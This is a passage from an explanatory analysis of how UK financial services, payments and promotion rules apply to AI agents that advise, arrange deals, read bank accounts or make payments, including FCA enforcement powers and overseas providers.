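Targeted support does not fit AI neatly, because a firm decides in advance which groups it will help and what it will suggest to them, whereas a language model can tailor its answer to each person. If the model uses details beyond the group's common characteristics, the firm may be giving individual advice. Mills thinks the FCA could eventually adjust targeted support to let firms personalise more with AI, if the models become more capable and make fewer errors.

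### Arranging, managing, lending and insurance

A company can stay clear of advice and still need authorisation for something else its agent does.

| Activity | What an agent might do | Defence the company might try |
|---|---|---|
| Arranging deals in investments | Fill in and submit an application to buy a fund | "We only connect buyers and sellers" |
| Managing investments | Choose which shares to buy and sell | "The user sets the limits" |
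| Credit broking | Introduce the user to a lender | "We only show advertisements" |
| Insurance distribution | Compare policies and switch the user to one | "We only provide information" |

Article 25 covers two kinds of arranging. The first is making arrangements that bring about a particular deal. Under the FCA's guidance, this depends on whether the company's involvement is important enough that the deal would not happen without it. The second is making continuing arrangements whose purpose is to help people make deals, and is potentially much wider.

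*FCA Authorisation and Data Protection Considerations for Firms using AI* (DRCF, 2025) describes a company that had built an AI tool to take notes for financial advisers, update their customer records and draft documents, including letters explaining why a product suited a client. The tool did not deal with the advisers' clients or choose investments, but the FCA still thought the company's current and planned activities could count as either form of arranging. The FCA's response was informal and left the decision to the company, so it is weak evidence of what counts as arranging. Still, a company whose agent submits investment applications for consumers has more reason to think it may be arranging than one whose tool takes notes for advisers.

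The best-known exclusion for technology companies covers merely providing the means for parties to communicate, as a telephone network or an email service does. An agent that picks a fund and completes the application does much more than carry messages. The exclusion also applies only to the wider form of arranging, so a company that brings about a particular deal would need another defence.

Another exclusion covers deals that a client makes with or through an authorised person, such as a stockbroker. A provider whose agent sends every order to a licensed broker can rely on this exclusion only if an authorised person has advised on the deal or it is clear that the client is not seeking advice from the provider. A user who has just asked the agent what to buy is seeking advice. The provider also loses the exclusion if it keeps a commission from someone other than the client. Some exclusions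 are unavailable to companies that count as investment firms under rules inherited from the EU.

A provider has a better case for not needing authorisation if its app refers people to an independent, authorised adviser and takes no further part. The Order has an exclusion for introductions of this kind.

Credit broking includes introducing an individual to a lender, presenting a loan agreement and helping with the preparatory work. An exclusion covers some of this work when the broker receives no fee, but it does not cover introductions. According to the FCA's perimeter report, regulation covers business loans under £25,000 to sole traders and some small partnerships, but not loans to limited companies. The provider of an agent that helps a plumber borrow £10,000 may therefore need authorisation if the plumber is a sole trader, but not if the borrower is the plumber's company. Most home loans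 come under separate mortgage activities.

Insurance distribution covers advising on policies, arranging them and helping with claims. Mills gives the example of someone who asks an agent whether they are paying too much for insurance. The agent explains the policy, compares alternatives, checks what they exclude and later switches the customer to another policy. Explaining the policy may be unregulated. A provider that gives information and does nothing else to help conclude a contract can rely on an exclusion from regulation, but switching the customer goes well beyond giving information.

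### One product in four versions

Suppose the company behind the saver's app releases four versions of it, each doing more than the last.

An app that explains how Isas (tax-free savings accounts) work when a saver asks probably does not need authorisation. It might describe the £20,000 annual allowance and the difference between cash and investment Isas. *Agentic AI, financial advice and the regulatory boundary* (Davies, 2026) also treats an AI that explains an Isa as providing information.

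It is unclear whether the app does more than explain. If it describes one company's investment Isa in glowing terms and links to the application form, it may be promoting or recommending that product. This does not depend on whether the app's information is accurate. The app could cost the saver money by giving the wrong allowance and still not be giving regulated advice, and even an excellent fund recommendation could be illegal.

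Providing an app that tells a saver which named fund to buy probably requires authorisation, because the recommendation is an opinion on the merits of a particular investment. PERG generally treats software's buy, sell or hold signals for particular investments as advice given by the person responsible for providing the software.

An exception applies if users control the settings and inputs enough that they, not the software, have generated the signal. If the saver asks for all global index funds that charge less than 0.2% a year, in order of cost, the app is applying the saver's own criteria, and the list is closer to fact than advice. But if the saver asks for "a good fund", the model has to supply the criteria, so typing the request gives the saver little control over the result.

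**The app sends the saver to a lender for commission.** The saver wants £5,000 to buy a car. The app finds a lender, passes on the saver's details and earns £50 if the loan goes ahead. This is probably credit broking. The commission makes it hard for the company to argue that it is not acting by way of business, though the definition of credit broking does not require commission.

What counts as an introduction is less clear. Showing every user the same advertisement is different from an agent choosing a lender for one user and passing on their information. A personalised link falls between the two. Commission also creates a risk for the saver, because an agent might promote expensive products to earn more, as Which? warned in its response to the Mills Review.

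**It trades within limits the saver has set.** The saver connects the app to a stockbroking account and tells it to invest the £10,000 in UK shares, with no more than £500 in any one company. The app decides what to buy and when. This probably counts as managing investments, which means managing someone else's assets with discretion, because the limits still let the app choose between hundreds of companies.

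If the saver instead wrote exact rules, such as buying £100 of one fund each month and selling if the price fell by 10%, the app would have almost no discretion. The company would then probably not be managing the saver's investments, but it might still be arranging deals or dealing as the saver's agent.

A company could also dispute whose discretion it is, saying that the saver is managing their own money with a tool. This is plausible if the saver designs the strategy, picks the AI model and runs the software on their own computer, but much less so if the company advertises hands-off investing and supplies everything. The question already matters in practice abroad. Mills cites 2026 announcements from the US brokers Robinhood and Public about AI agents on their platforms.

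### Why personal context makes the question harder

The FCA acknowledged in November that a language model's use of personalised context can complicate these questions. When an authorised firm's model bases a suggestion on someone's circumstances, that can make it a personal recommendation. An unauthorised company can give regulated advice without any personal information, but context makes its model more likely to move from giving general information to suggesting a specific investment.

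Suppose the saver asks, "What should I do with £10,000?" A model that has no information about them will probably describe some options. If a model's memory records that they are 34, have no debts and already use a certain investment platform, it may name a fund on that platform, which looks much more like advice.

This makes a product hard to assess before launch. A company's lawyers can check a fixed questionnaire and every result it can produce, but they cannot check every possible conversation. Tests on new accounts, which have no stored history, could miss the answers most likely to count as advice.

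Advice can also build up over several messages. A saver might receive a list of three funds from the model, answer questions about their plans, and then read that one of the three matches what they want. The conversation as a whole contains a recommendation, even though the list alone is only information.

A provider might argue that users supply the context and so control the result, as with the exception for software signals. This argument is stronger for settings than for memories. A user who sets a maximum fee knows what effect it will have, but one who mentioned a new baby in March may not expect it to affect a fund suggestion in October, or even know that it did.

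### What a disclaimer can and cannot change

Albu reported that the FCA expects AI providers to use disclaimers. These can warn users about a model's limits, but they usually do not change whether a company needs authorisation.

Whether a company needs authorisation depends on what it does. If its app tells a saver that a fund suits them and that they should buy it, that is a recommendation even if the app adds "this is not financial advice".

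Disclaimers can matter in borderline cases because they affect how a reasonable person understands an answer. Suppose an app lists five funds with a note that it sorted them by cost and did not consider whether any suits the user. If the note is true, it supports treating the list as information. If the app actually chose the funds using the user's age and income, the note is false and makes the company's position worse.

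Safeguards are more useful because they change the product. A company could stop its model from recommending named investments, or send requests for such recommendations to an authorised adviser. Either safeguard could keep the company from giving regulated advice, but only if it works reliably. A model that declines at first but names a fund when asked again would offer little protection.

Disclaimers also tell people what protection they have, which many do not know. According to Katten's *Charlotte Hill discusses FCA findings on young investors*, 44% of 666 UK investors aged 18 to 40 wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated. In addition, 32% wrongly thought that the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints, or the Financial Services Compensation Scheme would cover them if AI advice went wrong. In the survey for Mills, only around two in five people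 correctly identified their level of protection when using AI tools for financial advice.

A good disclaimer would therefore warn users that they may have no right to go to the ombudsman or claim compensation. "This is not financial advice" includes neither warning and could be legally wrong.

### Do general-purpose chatbots already give regulated advice?

The FCA said in its March 2026 perimeter report that people who use general-purpose language models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, are not receiving regulated advice. It had first raised the issue in December 2025. The FCA said that these tools are not designed to help consumers with financial advice, research or decisions, but that a language model that a company deploys specifically to give financial advice "likely falls within the perimeter".

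The report separates issues that need changes to the perimeter from other issues outside it. The FCA put chatbots in the second group and did not ask the government to regulate them. It said its focus was on making sure consumers understand which services are regulated.

On 11 August 2026, Gareth Fatchett of FS Legal Solicitors challenged the FCA's position that people who use chatbots to make investment decisions are not receiving regulated advice. Fatchett noted that the FCA accepted that people were using chatbots this way and that the answers could be misleading. Fatchett and colleagues tested the position by asking several widely available models for specific financial advice. The article describes a possible "obvious breach" of the regulatory perimeter, but acknowledges "genuine legal complications".

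The wording of article 53 gives Fatchett's argument considerable support. It has no exception for general-purpose tools, and an unauthorised company can give regulated advice without making a personal recommendation. If a chatbot tells a user to buy a named fund, its answer seems to fit the article's definition. The guidance on software signals also suggests that a company can give advice through a program. In November the FCA told technology companies to look at what their agents do, whatever the companies call themselves, so it would be inconsistent to exempt a tool because it is labelled "general-purpose".

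The business condition is the FCA's best defence. A company that answers questions about cooking, homework and computer code can argue that investment advice is not a separate business. Asking a model for a fund recommendation shows that it will give one, but not how often it does so or how this contributes to the company's income. But a small share of a very large service can still be a lot of advice, and the company may charge a subscription and know that customers use the product for investing.

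A provider could also rely on an exclusion for written advice in newspapers and regularly updated news or information services. It applies if the principal purpose of the whole service is neither to give investment advice nor to lead people to buy or sell investments. A general-purpose chatbot easily meets this purpose condition, but it is harder to say that a private conversation, different for each user, is a news or information service of the kind the exclusion covers.

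Fatchett's case is therefore strong for some individual answers but weaker as a claim that all these companies are breaking the law. The FCA's position is plausible for a chatbot that occasionally discusses investments, but too broad if applied to every answer from every general-purpose tool. The FCA gave no detailed legal reasoning for its position in the report, and a court would not have to agree with it.

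New features make the FCA's distinction harder to maintain. A company that adds a personal finance tool to a general chatbot and invites users to connect their accounts has designed part of the product to help with financial decisions, even though the rest of the chatbot remains general-purpose. Such a company should not rely on the FCA's general statement.

If Fatchett is right, some AI companies need to get authorisation or stop their models from recommending investments. Stopping the recommendations would protect some users from bad ones, but would also take help away from people who cannot afford an adviser. If the FCA is right, the companies can carry on, and users who lose money mostly have to rely on general consumer law. In April, the FCA's chief executive and a Treasury minister agreed that their organisations should work together to understand AI's effect on the perimeter, according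 to HM Treasury, but they did not decide which view was correct.

### Financial promotions and social media platforms

A company that gives no advice can still break the law by promoting a financial product. Section 21 of the Act prohibits an unauthorised person from communicating, in the course of business, an invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity. The FCA explains that the prohibition does not apply if an authorised person has approved the content or an exemption covers it. Since February 2024, most authorised firms have needed specific permission to approve other companies' promotions.

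"Investment activity" in the promotion rules covers deposits and many consumer loans, because the rules use their own lists of "controlled" activities and investments, which are in vLex's *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Financial Promotion) Order 2005* (2005). An app that can lawfully recommend a savings account without permission to advise may therefore still have to consider the promotion rules, although some deposit advertising is exempt.

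A neutral answer to a question, such as telling the saver that a fund charges 0.2% a year, is not usually a promotion, but telling them to "open an account today and get £50" is an inducement. Payment from the fund company makes it more likely that the answer is meant to persuade. Mills expects AI companies to experiment with referral arrangements, paid placement and preferential routing, which sends users to certain firms first.

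The approval system fits AI badly because a chatbot may phrase the same promotion differently for every user, whereas an authorised firm can check a poster or video before anyone sees it. The chatbot may also add a claim that nobody approved, such as that a fund is safe. A provider could have the model repeat fixed, approved wording, but it would then lose much of the persuasive power that attracts advertisers.

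Agents could also make an existing exemption riskier for customers. Companies can market some investments, including high-risk ones, without following the FCA's rules if the customer certifies that they are wealthy or an experienced investor. The FCA says people often certify themselves when they should not, and it wants the government to abolish self-certification. An agent that fills in forms might complete the certification without its user understanding what protection they have given up.

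The promotion rules help explain why the FCA addressed social media platforms as well as AI companies. Platforms carry posts from financial influencers, some of them fraudulent. At the April meeting with the Treasury, the FCA's chief executive said the regulator could publish warnings about offenders but could not force platforms to remove their content. The FCA has asked for stronger obligations on technology platforms, according to Lewis Silkin. It also wants to work closely with the communications regulator, Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, because AI-generated promotions can fall within both regulators' remits.

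A platform has a better defence when it only hosts other people's posts, because the rules exempt a "mere conduit", which passes on someone else's message without selecting, changing or controlling it. The platform is no longer a mere conduit if its own agent writes the promotion, or picks an investment from users' posts and urges someone to buy it. The FCA could then treat the platform as the promoter without needing new powers over hosted content.

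## When an agent that pays or reads bank accounts needs authorisation

The rules on payments are separate from those on investments, loans and insurance, and are mainly in two sets of regulations. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 cover payments and access to accounts. The Electronic Money Regulations 2011 cover companies that issue electronic money, such as the balance in a prepaid wallet.

The government plans to modernise both sets of regulations. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published on 14 July, acknowledged that the 2017 Regulations predate AI and "may not fully facilitate the use of agentic AI". The consultation closed on 6 October. According to Buckingham Capital Consulting's *UK payment services regulation 2026* (2026), both sets were still in force in October and firms' obligations had not changed. A provider that launches an agent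 now therefore has to work with the existing definitions.

### Reading an account

*The Payment Services Regulations 2017* define an account information service as an online service that provides "consolidated information on one or more payment accounts" held with another provider. The company may show the user the raw data or process it first. A dashboard of several bank balances is the standard example, and the FCA's *PERG 15.3 Payment services* adds personalised comparison services that show account information. A language model that reads a saver's transactions and replies "you can afford to lock away £6,000" is arguably providing account information after processing it.

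Albu's summary of the FCA's November page lists "authorised information services" among the activities that may need authorisation. The Regulations contain no such activity, so Albu almost certainly meant "account information services".

In the FCA's view, a company provides this service only if someone has accessed a payment account and the user receives consolidated information from it. If a saver uploads a bank statement instead of connecting the account, nobody has accessed the account, so the provider probably does not need permission. An agent that reads a balance only to decide what to do next, and never reports it to the user, might also fall outside the definition. Few agents would work this way, since users will ask what they found.

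The account must also be a payment account. To decide whether it is, the FCA looks at the account's purpose, how freely customers can pay money in and out, and how they use it in practice. Current accounts, credit card accounts and flexible savings accounts can qualify. Fixed-term deposits with restricted withdrawals and some cash Isas do not. The £10,000 saver's old account probably qualifies if it allows payments to other people. This is less clear if money can go only to a linked current account.

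### Ordering a payment

A payment initiation service is an online service that starts a payment order at the user's request from a payment account held with another provider. Many online shops offer one as "pay by bank". The FCA says the company providing the service needs no existing relationship with the shop, so the definition can also cover an agent that pays anyone the user names.

A provider would gain little by arguing that the words "at the user's request" do not cover an agent that acts alone on an old instruction. The provider would be admitting that its agent had spent a customer's money without being asked.

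Regulation 69 bars a payment initiation provider from changing the amount or payee the payer has specified. This rule is easy to apply to an instruction such as "pay £90 to this company", but harder with "pay whatever I owe".

Both services count only if a company provides them as "a regular occupation or business activity". As with investments, the FCA takes this to mean an activity in its own right, so the maker of a general-purpose agent might argue that paying bills is ancillary to selling subscriptions. The argument is weaker if the company advertises the feature or earns a fee on each payment.

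### What an applicant has to show

According to the law firm Harper James, companies that offer payment initiation should apply to become authorised payment institutions, while those that offer only account information can apply for registration. Banks and e-money institutions can provide payment services under the permission they already have.

The initial capital that *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* require depends on the service. A company that provides several services needs only the highest applicable amount.

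| Service | Initial capital |
|---|---|
| Account information | None |
| Money remittance | €20,000 |
| Payment initiation | €50,000 |
| Other services, such as running payment accounts or issuing cards | €125,000 |

These sums are small for a large AI company. The other conditions for authorisation may take more work. The applicant must be a UK company with its head office in the UK, so a US developer would need a British subsidiary. The subsidiary would also have to satisfy the FCA that its links with the parent company will not prevent effective supervision. If an applicant has other business that could hinder supervision, the FCA can require it to provide its payment services through a separate company.

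An applicant must also provide a business plan with a three-year budget forecast, and show that it has suitable managers and sound controls. Payment initiation and account information providers need professional indemnity insurance or a comparable guarantee. For payment initiation, this must cover the firm's potential liability for unauthorised payments and payments that go wrong. An insurer would therefore have to price the risk of an agent's mistakes with little past data.

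In its application, the company must assess the risks of fraud and misuse of personal data, and describe how it protects its systems, including those it outsources. A provider that rents its language model from another company would have to explain how it controls that model. But the FCA can refuse an application only if the company fails to meet one of the conditions, so it could not refuse one because of a general unease about AI agents.

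### The exclusion for technical suppliers

Companies that support payment services without ever possessing the money do not need permission. Examples in the Regulations include data storage, authentication, information technology and communication networks. A cloud company that hosts a bank's payment software can rely on this exclusion, and an AI developer that supplies a model to an authorised payment firm probably can too.

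The exclusion expressly does not cover payment initiation or account information services, so an agent's provider cannot rely on it for either service, even though it is a technology company that never holds the money. Providers of these services typically don't hold customers' money, so without this exception nearly all of them could call themselves technical suppliers. Both services were new to the regime in 2017, and their risks come from access to accounts.

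The same AI company may therefore be both a technical supplier, when a bank uses its model to check payments for fraud, and a payment initiation provider, when its own consumer app sends that bank an instruction to pay a bill.

### Three ways to pay a £90 electricity bill

Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay a £90 electricity bill. The agent could use a debit card stored in the app, order a bank transfer through open banking (the system that lets regulated companies connect to customers' bank accounts), or pay from a digital wallet that it controls. The customer might not notice which method the agent used.

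| | Stored card | Open banking transfer | Agent's wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the £90 beforehand? | The customer's bank | The customer's bank | The company that issued the wallet |
| Who gives the order? | The agent submits the card details for the customer | The payment initiation provider sends it to the bank | The agent instructs the wallet's issuer |
| Who has a contract with the customer? | The bank for the card, the provider for the app | The bank for the account, the payment initiation provider for the payment | The issuer for the wallet, the provider for the app |
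| Who is likely to need permission? | The bank and the electricity company's card processor | The agent's provider, unless a licensed partner starts the payment | The issuer, and perhaps the agent's provider |

If the agent pays with the stored card, its provider probably needs no payments licence. The FCA considers that a company is not providing payment initiation when it passes card details and a payment order to the payer's bank, as long as it does not obtain the customer's security credentials. A company is also not issuing a payment instrument when its app sends card details, or a token that stands in for them, to a payment firm for processing. Freshfields (2026) reports that card networks are introducing single-purpose tokens for AI agents, with spending limits that the customer sets.

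If the agent also reads a one-time code from the customer's text messages and enters it to pass the bank's security check, the provider may have obtained a security credential. It could then no longer rely on the FCA's view. The FCA's guidance also dates from January 2021 and describes apps that pass on a customer's order, not agents that decide when to pay.

The open banking transfer is the clearest case for a licence, because the agent's provider starts a payment from an account at another company, even though the money stays in that account until the bank sends it. If the agent first checks the balance and tells the customer there is enough to cover the bill, the provider may also be offering an account information service. A bank is in a different position when its own agent pays from an account the customer holds with that bank, because the account is not at another provider.

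Whether the agent's provider needs permission for the wallet depends mainly on who owes the customer the money. Electronic money is, broadly, electronically stored value that a company issues in return for funds, gives the holder a claim on that company, and is accepted by others as payment. If the customer loads £200 into the wallet and the provider owes them that balance, the provider is probably issuing electronic money and needs permission under the 2011 Regulations. A £200 credit with the electricity company would not be electronic money if only that company accepted it.

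The provider could instead use a wallet from a licensed e-money firm. That firm would hold the £200 and have to safeguard it, but the agent would still be initiating payments from an account at another company. The FCA says that e-money accounts can be payment accounts, so the provider may need permission for payment initiation even though it issues no e-money itself. This example supports Buckingham Capital Consulting's advice that companies look at the whole operating model.

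A provider could also collect the £90 in its own bank account and then pay the electricity company. In the FCA's view, a bill payment firm is outside the Regulations if it receives the money on the electricity company's behalf, so that the customer's debt is settled when the firm is paid. Otherwise the firm may be carrying out money remittance, which needs permission. A personal AI agent normally works for the customer, so its provider would find it hard to show that it was collecting for the electricity company unless the two had an agreement. If the debt wasn't settled when the provider received the money, and the provider failed before paying the bill, the customer would still owe £90.

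Another exclusion covers payments through a commercial agent with authority to negotiate or conclude a purchase for the buyer or the seller, but not both. It might help the provider of a shopping agent that takes customers' money and places orders. It is little use for paying a bill under an existing contract, where there is nothing left to negotiate. A provider that also had authority to act for shops could lose the exclusion.

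### Relying on a licensed partner

A company can avoid getting its own licence by working with a firm that has one. The licensed partner connects to the bank, reads the account or starts the payment, and answers to the FCA for that service.

The partner also has a legal right of access. If the customer consents, banks must let regulated firms see payment accounts and start payments from them. HM Treasury explains that banks currently provide this access free of charge and cannot demand a contract first. A bank can still deny access for reasons such as suspected fraud, but it has much less freedom to turn away a regulated firm than an unknown agent with a customer's password. The right does not cover opening a new savings account or accepting its terms.

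The arrangement depends on who serves the customer. The FCA distinguishes three roles for a company that works with an account information provider:

- A technical supplier gathers and processes data for the licensed firm but does not itself give the information to the user. It needs no registration.
- A representative presents the licensed firm's service in its own app. The law calls this company an "agent" too, but it means a business that acts for a payment firm, not a piece of software. The customer's agreement must be with the licensed firm, and the app must make the relationship clear.
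- A company that receives the data and uses it to offer its own account information service must be authorised or registered itself, even if a licensed firm collected the data.

Many AI products could fall into the last group. A chatbot might get transactions from a licensed partner, combine them with stored information about the user, and answer questions under its own brand. To act as the partner's representative instead, the provider would have to show the user which part of the service belongs to the partner. A logo can do this easily on a web page, but it is awkward to do in a conversation where one reply mixes bank data with general advice.

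A partner's licence also covers only the partner's service. If the agent picks the wrong electricity company and the partner sends £90 exactly as instructed, the customer loses money even though the licensed service worked correctly. The licence does not determine who refunds a wrong payment. Using a payments partner does not give the provider permission to recommend funds or introduce borrowers to lenders.

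The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects AI to expand the role of payment initiation providers, which could interpret what a customer wants over time and manage recurring or conditional payments. If the licensed firm runs the agent itself, one company both decides on the payment and orders it, which would make responsibility clearer than splitting the two tasks between an AI company and a partner in the background.

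### Customers who hand over their passwords

Some of the agents that US banks found in customers' accounts had logged in with the customers' own passwords. Logging in with a customer's password would not exempt a provider from regulation in the UK, because the definitions of the two services do not depend on how a company accesses the account. A provider whose agent logs in, reports the balance and pays the electricity bill appears to be offering both services.

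A licence would not make it safe to impersonate the customer either. Licensed firms must identify themselves to the bank and communicate securely. In 2021 the FCA's *CP21/3* proposed that banks give these firms access to retail and small business accounts through dedicated interfaces, which let a bank identify the company connecting and distinguish its requests from the customer's.

A provider might argue that it only supplies a tool, which the customer uses to instruct their own bank. The FCA accepts a similar argument for mobile networks, which do not provide a payment service when a customer only uses a phone to authenticate a payment that does not go through the network. This reasoning would also protect the maker of an ordinary web browser, but it is less convincing for a company whose model, running on the company's servers, reads the bank's page and chooses which button to press.

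At the other extreme, someone might download an open model and run it on a laptop to pay their own bills. In that case, there may be no company providing an online service, and so nobody to authorise. Some agents fall between these cases because they run partly on the user's device and partly on a provider's servers, and it is unclear from the 2017 definitions which of them need authorisation.

### Stablecoins and other cryptoassets

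Sending £90 in stablecoins from the agent's wallet, however, is not normally a regulated payment service. Stablecoins are cryptoassets designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the pound. The Regulations apply to "funds", meaning cash, money in accounts and electronic money, and HM Treasury confirms that they do not currently cover stablecoins used for payments. A token that meets the definition of electronic money would count as funds.

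This gap is narrower than it looks. If the electricity company accepts only pounds, somebody has to exchange the stablecoins for pounds and make an ordinary payment, which may need permission. Companies that exchange cryptoassets or hold them for customers must already register with the FCA under money laundering rules. Under a new regime, issuing UK stablecoins, safeguarding cryptoassets and arranging deals in them will also become regulated activities. Tokenised deposits, which are bank deposits recorded on a shared digital ledger, already count as deposits.

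The government intends to bring stablecoins issued under the new UK rules within payments regulation. It would treat most foreign ones as cryptoassets, unless it had recognised the other country's rules. The providers of two agents could then need different permissions, even if the agents paid the same bill in similar-looking tokens.

### What the Treasury may change

The government proposes to keep payment initiation and account information as separate regulated activities, but has asked whether their definitions are still suitable. It would keep the perimeter in legislation and leave more of the detailed rules to the FCA. It has also asked how the rules on consent, authentication and liability should adapt to payments by agents. Pinsent Masons suggests that a new regulated category for agentic payment initiation could emerge. Such a category could cover the decision to pay as well as the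 order sent to the bank.

Another government proposal would help with monthly bills by giving payment initiation firms a legal right to set up variable recurring payments with banks. These let a customer authorise a series of payments of different amounts, and some are already running under a new commercial scheme. The government also proposes to keep the rule that requires the largest banks to let customers move money automatically between their own accounts for free, which an agent could use to top up a savings account.

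The government is concerned that large companies could use banks' free connections at great scale, and wants the FCA to be able to decide when banks may charge for access. An AI company with millions of users checking their balances would be an obvious candidate for charges.

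## What the FCA can do about unauthorised agents

The FCA must persuade a court before using most of the stronger powers it threatened unauthorised companies with in November. Customers also have rights against these companies, and in some cases against the authorised firms that deal with those companies.

| Power or right | Source | Who decides | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution for acting without authorisation | Financial Services and Markets Act, section 23 | Criminal court | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
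| Prosecution for an illegal financial promotion | Section 25 | Criminal court | The same |
| Prosecution for unlicensed payment services | Payment Services Regulations, regulation 138 | Criminal court | The same |
| Injunction | Section 380 | Civil court | An order to stop |
| Restitution | Section 382 | Civil court | Repayment of profits or losses |
| Customer's right to undo an agreement | Sections 26 to 30 | Court, or the FCA for some loans | Money back, plus compensation |

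### Prosecution

A company would be fined, since it can't go to prison. Under section 400 of the Act, its directors and managers can also be guilty if they agreed to the offence or their neglect led to it.

The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* gives a company a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid the offence. A provider that took legal advice and showed its product to the FCA before launch would have a much better defence than one that never considered the question. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot could also cite the FCA's published view that the chatbot's users are not receiving regulated advice. Fatchett disputes that view, but the FCA would struggle to prosecute a company for relying on it.

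Falsely claiming to be authorised is a separate offence under section 24, punishable by up to six months in prison. If the company displays the claim publicly, the maximum fine grows with each day of display. If a chatbot wrongly told users that its provider was "FCA regulated", the provider would have to show that it had taken proper care to prevent this.

Regulation 138 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* makes it an offence to provide a payment service in the UK without the right status, and does not include the due-diligence defence. The maximum sentence in a magistrates' court is three months, compared with six for breaking the general prohibition.

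### Injunctions, restitution and warnings

The FCA can ask a civil court for an injunction under section 380 of the Act (*Part XXV Injunctions and Restitution*). The court can order a company to stop if it is reasonably likely to break the law again. For an AI provider, that might mean switching off the feature that buys funds while leaving the rest of the app running.

Under section 382, the court can order a company to give up its profits from a breach, repay its customers' losses, or both. Suppose an unauthorised app steers 20,000 savers into a fund that costs each of them £50 a year more than an identical one. Few people would sue over £50, but the FCA could seek £1 million for all of them. The court can also make an order against anyone "knowingly concerned" in the breach, which could include an executive or a business partner.

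Public warnings are quicker because the FCA needs no court order. It publishes alerts about unauthorised firms on its Warning List, as its *Enforcement data* page explains. Section 139A of the Act lets the FCA publish information and advice it considers desirable, which seems wide enough to cover these alerts. A warning does not stop the service, but it gives banks and app stores a reason to reconsider dealing with the company.

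### Agreements that customers can undo

Under section 26, an unauthorised company can't enforce an agreement against a customer if it made the agreement while illegally carrying on regulated business. The customer can recover what they paid, plus compensation for any loss from having paid it. A saver who paid £10 a month for illegal investment advice from an app could reclaim the fees. It is less clear that they could use this section to make the app's provider cover a fall in the fund they invested in, because they paid that money to somebody else.

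Section 27 applies when an authorised firm makes an agreement with a customer because of something an unauthorised company said or did while carrying on regulated business illegally. Suppose the saver follows the app's advice and puts £10,000 into a fund through an authorised investment platform, and the investment falls to £8,000. The saver may be able to return the investment and get £10,000 back, leaving the platform with a £2,000 loss even though it gave no advice.

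The platform could ask a court to let it keep the money. The court can agree if that would be just and equitable, and must consider whether the platform knew that the app's provider was breaking the law. This favours a platform that did not know an agent was involved over one that had a commercial deal with a provider it knew to be unlicensed.

Section 27 affects most consumer loans only if the lender knew beforehand that the unauthorised company had some involvement. A lender that receives an application without knowing that an agent filled it in is therefore protected, but one that pays the agent's provider for introductions is not. The FCA, not a court, decides whether the lender may still enforce the loan.

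This has already caused trouble for a bank that made timeshare loans worth £47 million through an unauthorised broker, according to the law firm Birkett Long. The bank said it had not broken the rule intentionally, and the FCA allowed it to enforce the loans. Lawyers for 45 borrowers then challenged the decision in the Upper Tribunal, alleging that the broker had made false statements and that the borrowers had been under pressure to sign.

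These rights have two gaps that matter for AI agents. Sections 26 and 27 do not cover accepting deposits, so a saver could not use them to undo a move into an ordinary cash account. They also depend on a breach of the general prohibition, so they do not apply when a provider lacks only a payments licence. Section 30 gives similar rights to customers who enter an agreement because of an illegal promotion, and it has no exception for deposits.

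### Providers based abroad

Many of the companies that build AI agents are American. The general prohibition covers only activities in the UK, but a company can carry on business there without a UK office. In *PERG 2.4 Link between activities and the United Kingdom*, the FCA says that a company based abroad may do so over the internet. Section 418 of the Act, in *Part XXIX Interpretation*, lists further cases that count as UK business, such as a foreign company running the activity from a UK establishment.

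A foreign provider may still be able to rely on the overseas persons exclusion. It is in article 72 of the Regulated Activities Order, part of *Chapter XVII Exclusions Applying to Several Specified Kinds of Activity* (2021), and is open to companies that do not carry on the activity from a permanent place of business in the UK. According to the FCA's *PERG 2.9 Regulated activities*, it broadly covers two situations:

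- The company deals with or through an authorised firm, or arranges deals for authorised firms to make.
- The business results from a "legitimate approach", meaning that the customer contacted the company without any solicitation, or that the company's marketing did not break the rules on financial promotions.

The promotion rules can also affect whether a foreign provider needs authorisation. If a saver in Leeds finds a US chatbot without seeing an advertisement and asks it which fund to buy, the provider may not need authorisation, even if the answer is regulated advice. The provider would lose this protection if it had illegally advertised its investing feature to people in the UK and the saver came because of the advertisement.

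The exclusion covers advising, arranging and dealing but not credit broking, so a US company whose agent finds loans for people in the UK can't use it. A provider that runs the activity from a London office can't use it either. An office that only does research might not count, but the company would have to show that its UK staff did not run the service.

The new regime for cryptoassets reaches further, because a foreign company that arranges a sale to a consumer can count as acting in the UK unless there is an authorised intermediary between them. The law has no similar rule for AI agents in general. In payments, regulation 138 also applies only to services provided in the UK, and a provider that serves British customers entirely online could argue that it provides them elsewhere.

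Even if the FCA won the legal argument, it would struggle to enforce the result against a company with no staff or money in the UK. A British court can issue an order against the company, but the FCA would need a foreign court's help to collect any money owed, and courts generally do not enforce other countries' criminal fines. Trying an executive might require extradition, which is slow and seems unlikely in a dispute about whether a chatbot gave advice. The FCA would therefore probably have to rely on warnings and on cooperation from foreign regulators and the company's business partners.

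### What the FCA has done so far

The FCA uses warnings far more than prosecutions. In 2025 it issued 2,329 warnings about unauthorised or potentially fraudulent firms, up from 2,240 in 2024. About two thirds of them (1,528) concerned crypto, according to its *Information on crypto-related alerts* (2026). It also closed about 1,600 websites in the final year of its 2022–2025 strategy.

The FCA secured 17 criminal convictions in the year to March 2026, up from five the year before, according to *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement* by the law firm Linklaters. Some were for fraud, insider dealing and money laundering, so the total does not show how often the FCA secures convictions just for lacking a licence. Open investigations stayed at 127, while fines against firms fell from 16 to seven.

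In 2025 the FCA took 74 enforcement actions against "finfluencers" (people who promote investments on social media), up from 27 in 2024, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA finfluencer enforcement action increases 174% in 2025*. In June 2025 the FCA joined at least eight other regulators in a week of action that led to three arrests, six criminal proceedings, 50 warning alerts and 650 requests to platforms to remove content.

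Some of these cases have ended in court. On 20 November 2026, four days before the FCA published its page on agents, Professional Adviser reported that the reality TV star Aaron Chalmers and the finfluencer Jason Agbodza had been sentenced for illegally promoting an unauthorised foreign exchange trading scheme (*Geordie Shore star and finfluencer sentenced for promoting high-risk investments*, 2026). By August, two of the FCA's finfluencer operations had cost it almost £250,000, according to *Cost of FCA action over illegal finfluencer promotions hits almost £250,000*.

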